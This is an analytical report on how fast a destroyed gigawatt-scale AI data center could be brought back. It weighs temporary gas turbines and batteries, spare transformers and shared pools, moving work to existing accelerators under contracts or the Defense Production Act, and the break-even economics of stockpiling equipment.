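A turbine cannot adjust its output as fast as an AI cluster's load changes. When the load drops, the turbine keeps driving the generator just as hard until its controls cut the fuel, so the generator speeds up and the frequency of the current rises above 60 hertz. On the grid, thousands of generators share the disturbance, but a site running by itself, known as an *island*, has only its own machines. Large swings in frequency can make protective equipment shut the site down, and repeated swings wear out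 the turbines.

Ghosh and colleagues simulated a power system disconnected from the grid, with a training load that varied between 200 and 300 megawatts. Eight turbines of 40 megavolt-amperes each had enough total capacity, but the frequency reached 61.5 hertz. (The US grid normally stays within 0.1 hertz of 60.) Adding two turbines reduced the frequency swings, but Ghosh and colleagues still advise against running a training site on turbines alone.

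Adding a *grid-following* battery did not steady the turbines, because it matches whatever frequency they set. A *grid-forming* battery sets the frequency itself and responds in about a tenth of a second. Four turbines with a 200-megavolt-ampere grid-forming battery and solar system kept the island stable. However, four turbines can't carry even the lowest load in that simulation, so the solar panels would have to supply a lot of energy. A rebuilder without a solar farm would need enough turbines to carry the whole average load, as well as the battery.

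The reference site's battery would need high power but little energy. If the demand of its 770 megawatts of servers fell by 80%, the load would drop by 616 megawatts. At 10% a minute, 34 turbines could together reduce their output by about 100 megawatts a minute, so they would catch up in about six minutes. Meanwhile the battery would absorb:

½ × 616 megawatts × 0.1 hours = about 31 megawatt-hours

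The site would need about 100 containers, even though six could hold that much energy, because a 6-megawatt-hour container that takes an hour to charge can absorb only 6 megawatts. At the $40 to $60 per kilowatt-hour that Ghosh and colleagues give, the containers would cost roughly $25 million to $37 million, not counting the inverters that connect them, which is little compared with the cost of the turbines.

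Software can do some of the smoothing. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that gives accelerators meaningless calculations whenever their power use dips. The program removed the power swings from a large training cluster and slowed the work by less than 3%. Jensen and colleagues object that this wastes energy and that the full swing reaches the generators if the software fails. An islanded site has no backup from the grid, so its owner should keep the batteries and use the software only to reduce the load on them.

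Before operators pause or restart a run, they also need to know how large a change in load their generators can handle. *Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids* (2026) gives a way to calculate this limit from the combined effect of successive load changes, because a second change can come before the generators have recovered from the first.

Serving customers produces a steadier load than training does. According to Ghosh and colleagues, this load peaks during business hours and falls to about half of capacity in the early morning. An owner whose batteries are late could therefore use the first turbines to serve customers, although a power failure would affect those customers more than it would affect a training run.

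### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's first Memphis data center ran on more than 30 gas turbines for over a year before the company received a permit in July 2025, according to E&E News' *Musk faces another lawsuit over data center power*. Environmental groups had counted as many as 35 turbines, with a capacity of about 420 megawatts. The permit covered 15, with 247 megawatts.

The company then built a larger plant for Colossus 2 across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It installed and started 27 turbines there between August and December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the civil rights group NAACP (2026). The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which represents the NAACP, says the turbines can generate up to 495 megawatts.

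Taft (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* that xAI installed 19 more portable turbines between late March and early May 2026, bringing the total to 46. A spreadsheet sent to the state regulator suggests that xAI had added more than 500 megawatts since mid-March. About nine months after installation began, Southaven therefore had roughly 1 gigawatt of turbines, as much as the reference site needs. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* that xAI has also installed eight converted jet engines.

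This is good evidence of how fast crews can install turbines, but weaker evidence of how fast an owner could recover from a sudden loss, because xAI had time to find the machines and arrange the gas supply before August 2025.

The Southaven turbines also show the legal risk of temporary generation. In July 2025, Mississippi's regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permit because they sat on trailers and each would stay less than 12 months. The NAACP sued in April 2026. By then the state had issued a permit, as Wittenberg (2026) reported in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. Gizmodo says the permit covers a 41-turbine plant.

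On October 30, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If each of the 27 turbines counted as one violation, the penalties could reach about $3.4 million a day. Leaving 495 megawatts of a campus idle would cost about $7 million a day, at the rough rate based on Carnegie's model, so an order to stop the turbines could cost an owner more than the fines.

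Even Mississippi's exemption would have been too short for a rebuilder, because it lasted 12 months and the average wait for a large transformer is 29 months. The owner of a destroyed site should apply for a full permit in the first weeks and ask regulators whether an emergency waiver can cover the time until they decide on the permit.

Other AI companies generate their own power, though mostly in plants they planned before construction. OpenAI's Abilene campus has a gas plant of about 360 megawatts. Crusoe, which is building that campus, has ordered 13 turbines based on jet engines, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026).

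### The queue for turbines

In mid-2026 GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of turbine orders and reservations, Siemens Energy had 69 and Mitsubishi had 35, according to Jaffe (2026), a writer at the energy training company EUCI. Wood Mackenzie estimates the world's manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, so these three companies' combined 220 gigawatts alone equal more than three years of global production.

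Estimates of the wait for a new turbine vary widely:

- Ghosh and colleagues, writing in July, gave 18 to 24 months for small mobile models.
- Siemens Energy's lead times were three years or more in August, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*.
- GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*.
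- A Wood Mackenzie analyst told Reuters in November that new US orders take about six years on average, as Bot Mutiny reports.

The longer figures are mostly for large turbines in permanent power plants, which a rebuilder would not use, but small turbines are getting scarce too. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that GE Vernova took orders for 61 turbines derived from jet engines in one quarter. Dan Poole of ReflowX told Reuters that new 14.5-megawatt units would take five years. The estimate of 18 to 24 months therefore looks optimistic for an order placed now.

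Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding, and Italy's Ansaldo has returned to the US market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). But Siemens Energy says demand could stay high through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

An owner in a hurry would have to look for used machines, rental fleets or turbines on order for another campus. Bot Mutiny cites prices of $1.5 million to $1.7 million per megawatt for used turbines in good condition, compared with $2 million to $2.5 million for new ones. A gigawatt of used turbines would cost about $1.6 billion, if that many were for sale. If a year of delay costs roughly $5 billion, the owner would recover the price by restarting about four months sooner, and could sell the turbines afterwards.

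Converted jet engines can also supply power, though not immediately. An analyst at Rystad Energy told the New York Times that they let a developer start up a data center in 24 months.

### How much of the setback temporary power removes

Suppose the reference site has enough gas and batteries, and its owner matches xAI's pace at Southaven, with 495 megawatts after 5 months and about 1 gigawatt after 9. The table shows how much computing, in cluster-months, would be lost before new transformers are working.

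| Power source | Cluster-months lost |
|---|---|
| No temporary power, transformers working after 31 months | 31 |
| 495 MW of turbines after 5 months | 18 |
| The same, and the rest after 9 months | 7 |
| No temporary power, but priority for new transformers | 6 |

Each month spent finding turbines would add about a month to the loss in the 1-gigawatt case. If the owner had to order new turbines and they took 24 months to arrive, they would run for only 7 months before the transformers were ready. If they took six years, they would arrive more than three years after the transformers.

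Turbines are therefore most useful to owners who can get them quickly but can't get priority for transformers. For owners with priority, even a very fast turbine project would give them little beyond some early power.

### The Recovery Transformer trial

The US government has tested how fast crews can install an emergency transformer called the Recovery Transformer, or RecX. The Department of Homeland Security worked on the design with the manufacturer ABB, the utility CenterPoint Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for utilities. It splits one very large transformer into three parts light enough to travel by road. Each part is rated at 200 megavolt-amperes, and together they convert 345 kilovolts to 138.

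The trial began at ABB's factory in St. Louis on the morning of March 12, 2012. Trucks carried the three units 900 miles to a substation near Houston, and all three were running 5 days and 10 hours after the start. T&D World's *Ready to Roll* (2013) explains how the team saved time:

- States issued transport permits in hours. Heavier units can need weeks of road and bridge studies.
- Workers could attach the bushings without entering the main tank, which kept moisture out. Treating the oil took less than a quarter of the usual time.
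- A crew of 35 experienced technicians followed a planned sequence of tasks in shifts of 12 to 14 hours. They did not work through the night.

Installing a conventional transformer takes two months or more, according to the DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Recovery Transformer (RecX)*. EPRI's *The Role of Recovery Transformers in an Integrated HILF Event Strategy* (2012) gives four weeks. The recovery transformer's design therefore saved between three weeks and about two months. That is useful, but much less than the time any finished spare saves by avoiding the wait for a factory to build one.

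Conditions were also favorable, since the team knew the drill was coming and the substation already had a foundation, working breakers and control equipment. A burned substation might have none of these, so its owner should allow extra weeks for repairs.

The RecX units carried no more than half their rated load in the following year. They were connected in parallel with three older transformers that had half the impedance (resistance to alternating current), so most of the current flowed through the older ones. The reference site could have the same problem if it connected borrowed transformers in parallel with surviving ones. Its engineers could avoid this by having each transformer supply its own group of halls.

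EPRI wanted a second phase to plan a national fleet, but in 2017 the Department of Energy advised Congress to rely on the industry's own sharing programs instead of a government reserve.

### Whether a private data center could use shared spares

The utilities' trade association set up the Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) in 2006 in response to the September 11 attacks. When EPRI described the program in 2012, its members were about 50 US transmission companies representing some 70% of the grid. Once the president has declared an emergency, members must sell a spare transformer to another member that loses a substation to terrorism, but not to one that loses a substation in an accidental fire.

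Grid Assurance, a company that several large utilities founded in the mid-2010s, covers more kinds of disaster than STEP. Its subscribers pay to keep transformers in shared warehouses and can buy them after an attack, earthquake or severe storm. Both serve companies that own transmission equipment.

Access to spare equipment therefore depends heavily on who owns the destroyed substation. If the local utility owns it, the utility may be able to use its own spares and those in the pools. Many large data centers own their substations, and an AI company in that position would have to request spares as an outsider. Utilities would be reluctant to give up spares they keep for hospitals and homes, especially if more attacks seemed likely.

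The shared transformers might not match a data center's voltages anyway. EPRI counted 1,547 US transformers with a high side of 345 kilovolts or more, and 689 of them convert 345 kilovolts to 138. Only four step down directly to 34 kilovolts, roughly the voltage at which a large data center can distribute power. Most of the others connect one transmission line to another, so a data center that borrowed one would need a second set of transformers to reach medium voltage. Data centers that connect at 138 kilovolts are more likely to find a suitable transformer, because utilities use many that step down from that voltage to serve towns.

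Wind and solar farms may be a better source of transformers. Their main transformers often link 34.5 kilovolts to 138, 230 or 345 kilovolts, and many can carry power in either direction after an engineering check. A farm's owner would lose revenue while the transformer was away, but an AI company could easily cover the loss.

The existing pools would probably not help a private gigawatt campus whose owner had made no prior arrangements. They could help if the owner had let the utility own the substation, used the utility's standard transformer design and negotiated a right to the utility's spares. These arrangements are much easier to make before the site is built than after it is destroyed.

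## Moving the work to accelerators the country already has

The quickest way to replace a destroyed cluster is to move its work to other accelerators that are already running. If they are the same type and the same company controls them, training could resume in one to three weeks, compared with 31 months to rebuild the reference site after a total loss. The United States has many times the number required, but most are in use, so other work has to stop.

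### The size of the American and Chinese fleets

Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That implies a world total of about 20 million. An earlier count gave 15 million. Epoch AI also found that the hyperscalers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total, up from 63% in early 2024.

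These figures show who owns the accelerators but not where they are. The only estimate by location, Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, is weaker. It mapped 482 clusters and put 77.6% of their computing performance in the United States and 10.8% in China, but it left out 304 clusters with missing data. If three-quarters of the world's accelerators were in the United States at the end of 2025, the country had about 15 million H100-equivalents.

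Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies have just over 5% of the world total, equivalent to about 1 million H100s, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. ChinaTalk's spring 2026 estimate includes both and comes to 2.8 million, of which about 1 million were abroad and 1.8 million in China. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese official's figure of 1,590,000 petaflops for the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit calculations, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure for China, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit calculations.

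Both fleets have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the American fleet has probably at least doubled. Subtracting rented capacity from the Institute for Progress's October total for China leaves about 3.6 million H100-equivalents in the country.

| H100-equivalents | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| In the country, end of 2025 | About 15 million | About 1.8 million |
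| In the country, late 2026 | 30 million or more | About 3.6 million |
| At a 1-gigawatt site | 950,000 | 370,000 |
| Site's share, end of 2025 | 6% | 21% |
| Site's share, late 2026 | About 3% | 10% |

A site with 3% of the country's accelerators can still hold most of the accelerators that one AI company uses. The next table compares the reference site with estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

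| AI developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Reference site as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 55% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 80% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 95% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 154% |

These companies have expanded since then, so the shares are now lower. But a developer that loses a gigawatt site probably can't make up the lost computing power with its remaining machines without stopping much of its other work.

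The five developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world total. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the hyperscalers rent the rest to other customers or use them to choose which posts and advertisements people see and to run features such as the AI summaries in Google Search. Most of the accelerators that could replace a lost cluster are therefore used for work other than frontier AI development.

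The existing accelerators are also spread over many sites. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracked in September 2026 held about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, or about half a percent each on average. The 99 sites in a later count averaged about 200 megawatts, so replacing the reference site would take the capacity of about five sites of that size.

Some of this capacity is idle at any moment. Epoch AI estimates that average power use is 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Much of the other 20% to 40% consists of short gaps between jobs and machines under repair, so a planner can't treat it all as available.

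### From the decision to the restart

The durations below are rough estimates. The first column is for accelerators that the operator already controls, of a type it has used before. The second is for another company's accelerators, of a type the operator's code has never run on.

| Step | Same company and type | Different company and type |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sites and agreeing terms | 1–3 days | 1–8 weeks |
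| Ending or pausing other work | 1–7 days | 1–12 weeks |
| Copying the checkpoint and data | Hours to 10 days | Hours to 10 days |
| Adapting the software | 1–3 days | 4–26 weeks |
| Testing and restarting | 2–5 days | 1–3 weeks |
| Total, with some steps in parallel | 1–3 weeks | 5–29 weeks |

**Ending other work** can take minutes or months. An operator can stop an internal experiment almost at once and resume it later from a checkpoint. A customer who rents accelerators may be entitled to notice and may need time to copy its data elsewhere. Large customers can be especially slow. In late February and early March 2026, the US government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and by June the Pentagon was about two-thirds through the change, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon was replacing AI models as well as the machines they ran on, so a customer who only needed different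 machines should be faster.

**Copying the checkpoint** is usually quick. Suppose a model has 5 trillion parameters and the checkpoint stores 14 bytes for each. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can send the resulting 70 terabytes in about an hour and a half. Training data can take longer if it includes video. At the same speed, 10 petabytes would take about nine days, although training can start once the first part arrives.

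**Adapting the software** causes the longest delay when the accelerators differ. Google mostly uses its own TPUs, while Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI get most of their computing capacity from Nvidia chips, though Amazon also has its own Trainium chips. Engineers have to rewrite the chip-specific code, check that the calculations still agree, and then tune the program until it runs at a reasonable speed. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips shows that this doesn't always work. Anthropic rents from both Google and Amazon, so switching should be easier for it than for most companies.

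Even a familiar type of accelerator may be hard to find in large numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two Amazon sites built for Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, perhaps half of all those in use. If one site were lost, Anthropic would already be using many of the remaining chips.

Before the full restart, engineers briefly run the model from an old checkpoint and compare the results with the original run. They may also need to change how they divide the work if the new site has a different number of accelerators.

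If the operator replaces the full capacity with existing accelerators, the interrupted run loses less than one cluster-month at the fast end of these estimates and nearly seven at the slow end. But the country still has fewer accelerators than before. Reassignment raises *f* in the setback formula for one owner by taking capacity from others, so it helps the country reach an AI milestone only if the displaced work mattered less to that milestone than the interrupted run.

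### Leaving accelerators in place or shipping them

An operator could move accelerators from several sites into one hall and connect them with a single fast network. Dismantling, shipping and retesting the racks would take perhaps 6 to 12 weeks. If the accelerators had been in use before the move, the operator would lose about 2 cluster-months of computing during a nine-week move.

Using the accelerators where they are avoids the loss from shipping them but may slow training. Over a 31-month wait, a 7% slowdown loses about 2 cluster-months, the same as shipping, so shipping makes sense only if training across separate sites would be more than 7% slower. Shipping also requires an empty hall with power and liquid cooling, and any such hall probably already has new accelerators on order.

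The case for shipping is much stronger if the destroyed site has lost its power connection but its accelerators survive. They are already idle, so moving them interrupts no computing.

### Capacity that does not suit a large training run

**Slow links** between machines can leave fast processors waiting for each other's results. Many clusters built for serving customers have slow links because it takes only a few machines to answer a question. Nvidia's H800, made for China under the 2022 export controls, has about the same processing speed as an H100 but slower links.

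**Small memory** forces the operator to divide the model among more accelerators. The 70-terabyte checkpoint in the example would fill the memory of nearly 900 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. A big cluster has far more accelerators than that, but when the model is divided more finely, they spend more of their time communicating and less of it computing.

**Older accelerators** take up too much space and power. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has slightly less than a third of an H100's computing performance, according to ChinaTalk's figures. Replacing the reference site would take about 3 million A100s, and the chips alone would draw 1,200 megawatts at 400 watts each.

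**Scattered sites** are the hardest to judge. If every site had to send a 2-byte update for each of the 5 trillion parameters after each step, it would send 10 terabytes each time. That would take about 13 minutes over a 100-gigabit link, while the step might take less than a minute. Much faster links help, and so does exchanging updates less often. Researchers have trained models across distant sites this way, but mostly smaller ones than a frontier company would want.

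An operator can avoid most of these problems by moving customer services from a large modern campus to smaller or older sites, then using the campus for training. This takes longer to organize, but each type of work ends up on machines that suit it.

### Contracts and voluntary agreements

Legally, the simplest way to move the work is to pay for the use of other accelerators. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a cloud company may own the destroyed cluster, and its contract with the developer may already state whether it must provide a substitute. The developer may also be able to rent from a competitor. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which develops rival models, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

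Companies that have to rearrange their work together may worry about antitrust law. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind priority ratings, also lets companies make voluntary agreements to cooperate under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust claims. This part of the Act does not expire with the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The government and the companies could therefore draft an agreement before any attack, with a list of sites, a price and the order in which other work would be displaced.

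### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two kinds of power in Title I of the Act. The government can require a company to fill a defense order before its other orders, and agencies use this power regularly, including for software. The government can also make companies accept contracts, and can itself allocate materials, services and facilities. It has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

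A priority order would work well for a cloud company, which already rents out accelerators, but less well for Meta. By default, a company can reject a priority order for a service it does not perform, and Epoch AI notes that Meta has no cloud division. A priority order also takes precedence over other contracts and orders, so it may not cover accelerators that a company uses for its own products. Taking those would probably require the allocation power, whose legal basis is less certain.

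To justify the order, the president would also have to find that the item is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the need cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). This would be easier to show for a military project than for a company's new chatbot.

The Act does not let the government seize a data center. It once allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

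Most of the Act's remaining powers appear due to lapse on December 11, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, extended them from September 30. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September. The powers also lapsed in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't issue new contracts with priority ratings during a lapse, although they can arguably place new orders under some existing ones.

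A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. Under the bill, the president would have to declare an emergency before forcing anyone to give up accelerators. This requirement would be a small obstacle after an attack on American soil, but it could matter after an accidental fire.

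### The threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive that he might invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected, and that Warren accused the administration of using the law to extort American companies.

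The government then instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In August the judge found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, Fortune (2026) reported. A week later, a Pentagon official said the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). In a separate case, a federal appeals court had declined to suspend the Pentagon's restrictions.

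The dispute was about the terms on which the military could use a model, so it did not test whether the government can reassign accelerators. Rozenshtein considers priority access to an existing product well established, but is much less sure that the government can force a company to make a new one. The dispute does show that an AI company will fight the government in court. A company that received a formal order would most likely comply under protest, because refusal carries criminal penalties. It would most likely also ask for a restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days.

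### Using a priority rating to speed up the rebuild

The government could also put priority ratings on the orders for replacement equipment. For the reference site, priority for transformers would save about 5 months after a total loss and about 20 months if only the power connection was destroyed, so the people who had lost the use of their accelerators would get them back sooner. A rating on four transformers would displace far fewer customers than taking 950,000 H100-equivalents, though it would not bind factories abroad.

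The administration has been using the Defense Production Act for energy. An executive order lets the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes funding for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Such funding adds supply over several years, but moving an order up a queue would take a separate decision under Title I.

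### State direction in China

The Chinese government would face fewer legal obstacles. A 2010 law on defense mobilization lets it requisition civilian property in return for compensation. State-owned telecom companies run many large data centers, and officials have been planning a national network to pool computing capacity. A private company would also find it hard to refuse an informal government request.

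It would be harder to find enough suitable accelerators. The table divides the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China using ChinaTalk's estimates.

| Type | H100-equivalents | Use in a large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 499,000 | The largest uniform group |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 452,000 | Powerful, but probably scattered |
| Other legal imports | 239,000 | Mixed ages; some have slow links |
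| Nvidia H20 | 224,000 | Better for serving customers |
| Nine smaller Chinese designers | 203,000 | Different software for each designer |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 202,000 | Older and slower |

Replacing a Chinese gigawatt site with a single type of accelerator would have taken about three-quarters of all the 910Cs in the country, and replacing Horinger would have taken about a sixth. Huawei's 2026 production has made both easier, but a Chinese planner still has much less choice than an American one. The Chinese government doesn't directly control the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the US could pressure the data centers' owners to withdraw it.

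### What the displaced work is worth

OpenAI's spending gives a rough price for the replacement capacity. According to Epoch AI, the company committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. That implies it spent about $17 billion in 2025, when it used an average of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At the same rate, replacing the reference site's 950,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $15 billion a year, or $1.2 billion a month. Over 31 months the total would be $38 billion, slightly more than the cost of the site itself. A company that had been renting the destroyed cluster would presumably stop paying for it, so its extra cost would be much lower.

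The service may be worth more than this price to the customers who lose it. OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 to serve around a billion people. That half was about 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year, so taking 950,000 would have shut down the whole service. If OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2026 along with its budget, 950,000 would be a little over a third of what it uses for customers.

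Spreading the loss across the country would do less harm, because the site holds only about 3% of the American accelerator fleet. Operators could first delay work that isn't urgent, then limit free chatbots or answer with smaller models. They could also rank posts and advertisements with simpler methods, but Epoch AI says the current ranking systems are probably very lucrative for Google and Meta, so both companies would want compensation. Pausing research experiments would spare customers, but it might delay the next model as much as pausing the training run would.

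Owners would resist giving up capacity, particularly to a competitor. They would still be paid under a priority order, but not for customers they permanently lose. Compensating them for those losses would probably free up accelerators faster than going to court.

The objection that AI services matter more in wartime is harder to answer. An existing model can help with cyber defense or logistics immediately, but a training run is of little use until it produces a better model. If the run was within weeks of finishing, moving it might well be worth the disruption. If it had another year to go, a government at war could reasonably leave the accelerators with their current users. The government could also claim some of the AI company's surviving accelerators for military work, leaving the company with even less capacity for training.

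## Deciding which spares to stockpile

At a US gigawatt site, spare transformers and switchgear would probably repay their cost. Keeping spare accelerators idle would pay off only if a month of the cluster's work were worth about $50 billion, more than 40 times what the same computing capacity costs to rent.

### A rule for any stockpile

A stockpile costs money every year because the equipment loses value and because the money tied up in it could have earned a return elsewhere:

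yearly cost = *P* × (*d* + *r*)

*P* is the price. *d* is the share of its value that the stock loses each year, including storage and upkeep, and *r* is the cost of capital, the interest or return that the owner's money has to earn. The benefit comes only if the owner has to use the stock:

yearly benefit = *q* × *m* × *V*

*q* is the yearly chance of a loss in which the stock would help, *m* is the number of months it would save, and *V* is the value of one month of the cluster's work. Cost and benefit are equal when

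*V* = *P* × (*d* + *r*) ÷ (*q* × *m*)

An owner who values each month saved at more than the break-even value should buy the stock. The break-even value is also the average price paid per month saved, so an owner with a limited budget can start with the stock that has the lowest break-even value.

Only months on the critical path count toward *m*. A stored chiller saves nothing if the site is waiting for transformers.

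A rough estimate based on Carnegie's model puts *V* at the reference site at a little over $400 million a month. Another rough estimate, the cost of renting the same computing capacity, is about $1.2 billion a month.

### A store of accelerators

Suppose an owner stores $30 billion of hardware, the amount that Epoch AI gives for a gigawatt of servers. The hardware loses 30% of its value a year, capital costs 10%, the yearly chance of a loss is 2%, and the stock saves 9 months. The break-even value is:

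$30 billion × 0.4 ÷ (0.02 × 9) = about $67 billion a month

The reference site has only $23 billion of IT hardware, which lowers the figure to $51 billion. Renting out the site's computing at any market price would bring in far less. SpaceX reportedly charged $15.50 an hour for each Nvidia Blackwell accelerator before cutting the price to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Even at $15.50, the site's 385,000 accelerators would bring in about $4.4 billion a month.

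The 2% figure is invented, but changing it doesn't justify the stockpile. If a month is worth $1.2 billion, stockpiling makes sense only if the owner expects an 85% chance of losing the site each year.

Nine months is also too high an estimate of the time a stockpile would save. Replacing the accelerators without one takes only about six months, and stored accelerators would still need a month or two of installation and testing. If the halls or the power connection were destroyed too, the stored accelerators would save no time.

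### A store of transformers and switchgear

The transformer price comes from LS Electric's $312 million contract for a large data center. That order may cover a bigger site than the reference site, which would make the price too high. The table adds an assumed $150 million for switchgear. Both kinds of equipment age slowly, so the yearly cost is 3% for wear, storage and upkeep plus 10% for capital.

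The months saved come from the middle estimates in the recovery schedule, and each row uses a 2% annual chance of the listed loss.

| Stock | Yearly cost | What the site lost | Months saved | Break-even value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators ($23 billion) | $9.2 billion | Accelerators only | 9 | $51 billion |
| Transformers ($312 million) | $41 million | Power connection only | 20 | $101 million |
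| Transformers ($312 million) | $41 million | Everything | 5 | $406 million |
| Transformers and switchgear ($462 million) | $60 million | Power connection only | 28 | $107 million |

Stockpiling accelerators costs between 125 and 500 times as much per month saved as stockpiling transformers. Most of the difference comes from the accelerators' price, which is more than 70 times that of the transformers. Accelerators also lose value faster and save fewer months than transformers do when only the power connection is lost.

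Spare transformers are clearly worth buying if the most likely loss is the power connection. They only just break even at Carnegie's rate if the whole site is more likely to be lost, because the owner still has to rebuild the halls.

Transformers and switchgear are also more useful when stockpiled together. Spare switchgear alone would save no time, while spare transformers alone would let the site reopen after 11 months. Stockpiling both would cut that to about 3 months.

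### How far the assumptions could move the result

Switchgear may take longer than 9 months. The law firm Foley cites a contractor, Terrapin Construction Group, that quoted 52 to 80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear in 2026. At 80 weeks, spare transformers alone would save 11 months instead of 20, and stockpiling switchgear too would save another 17 months. A useful set of spares also has to include high-voltage breakers.

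The cost of capital affects transformers most, because it makes up most of their yearly cost. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave pays 7% on nearly all its existing debt, but that buyers of its newer bonds want 15% to 16%. Raising the rate from 10% to 15% adds 38% to the break-even value for transformers and about 13% to that for accelerators.

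Changes in market prices could raise or lower the cost of holding spare transformers. According to Wood Mackenzie figures that Foley cites, power transformer prices have risen about 77% since 2019, or roughly 10% a year. An owner who bought a spare in 2019 could probably sell it at a profit now. New factories could bring prices back down by the end of the decade.

The case against stockpiling accelerators holds up better under different assumptions than the case for stockpiling transformers. Even with assumptions that favor accelerators (a yearly cost of 20% instead of 40%, a 5% chance of loss and 14 months saved), their break-even value is still $6.6 billion a month. With assumptions that count against transformers (a yearly cost of 25%, a 0.5% chance of loss and only 5 months saved), their break-even value rises to $3.1 billion a month, and they are no longer worth storing. The case for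 transformers depends on the chance of loss, which nobody can measure well.

A government might value each month saved far above the rental price if it thought national security depended on an AI project. It might also fear losing access to Taiwan's factories. If stored accelerators saved 24 months in that case, their break-even value would fall to $19 billion per month saved. But the government could save time much more cheaply by storing power equipment first.

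### How fast accelerators lose value

The 30% depreciation in the example is a compromise, because the evidence conflicts. Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) tracks rents for Nvidia's older accelerators, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* covers one-year rental contracts, and Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* groups posted rents by chip age. For resale prices, Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) gives a reseller's own figures, and 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026) relays data from the analytics firm Silicon Data.

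| Price | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, hourly rent | $4.10 (2020) | $1.02–$1.58 (2026) | Zeoli |
| H100, hourly rent on a one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | SemiAnalysis |
| Chips released since 2024, median hourly rent | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) | Sarı |
| Chips from before 2020, median hourly rent | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) | Sarı |
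| A100, purchase price | $10,000–$15,000 new (2023) | $2,800–$4,500 used (April 2026) | Standard Mobile Company |
| B200, resale price | Launch price | 158% of launch price (September 2026) | 金融界 |

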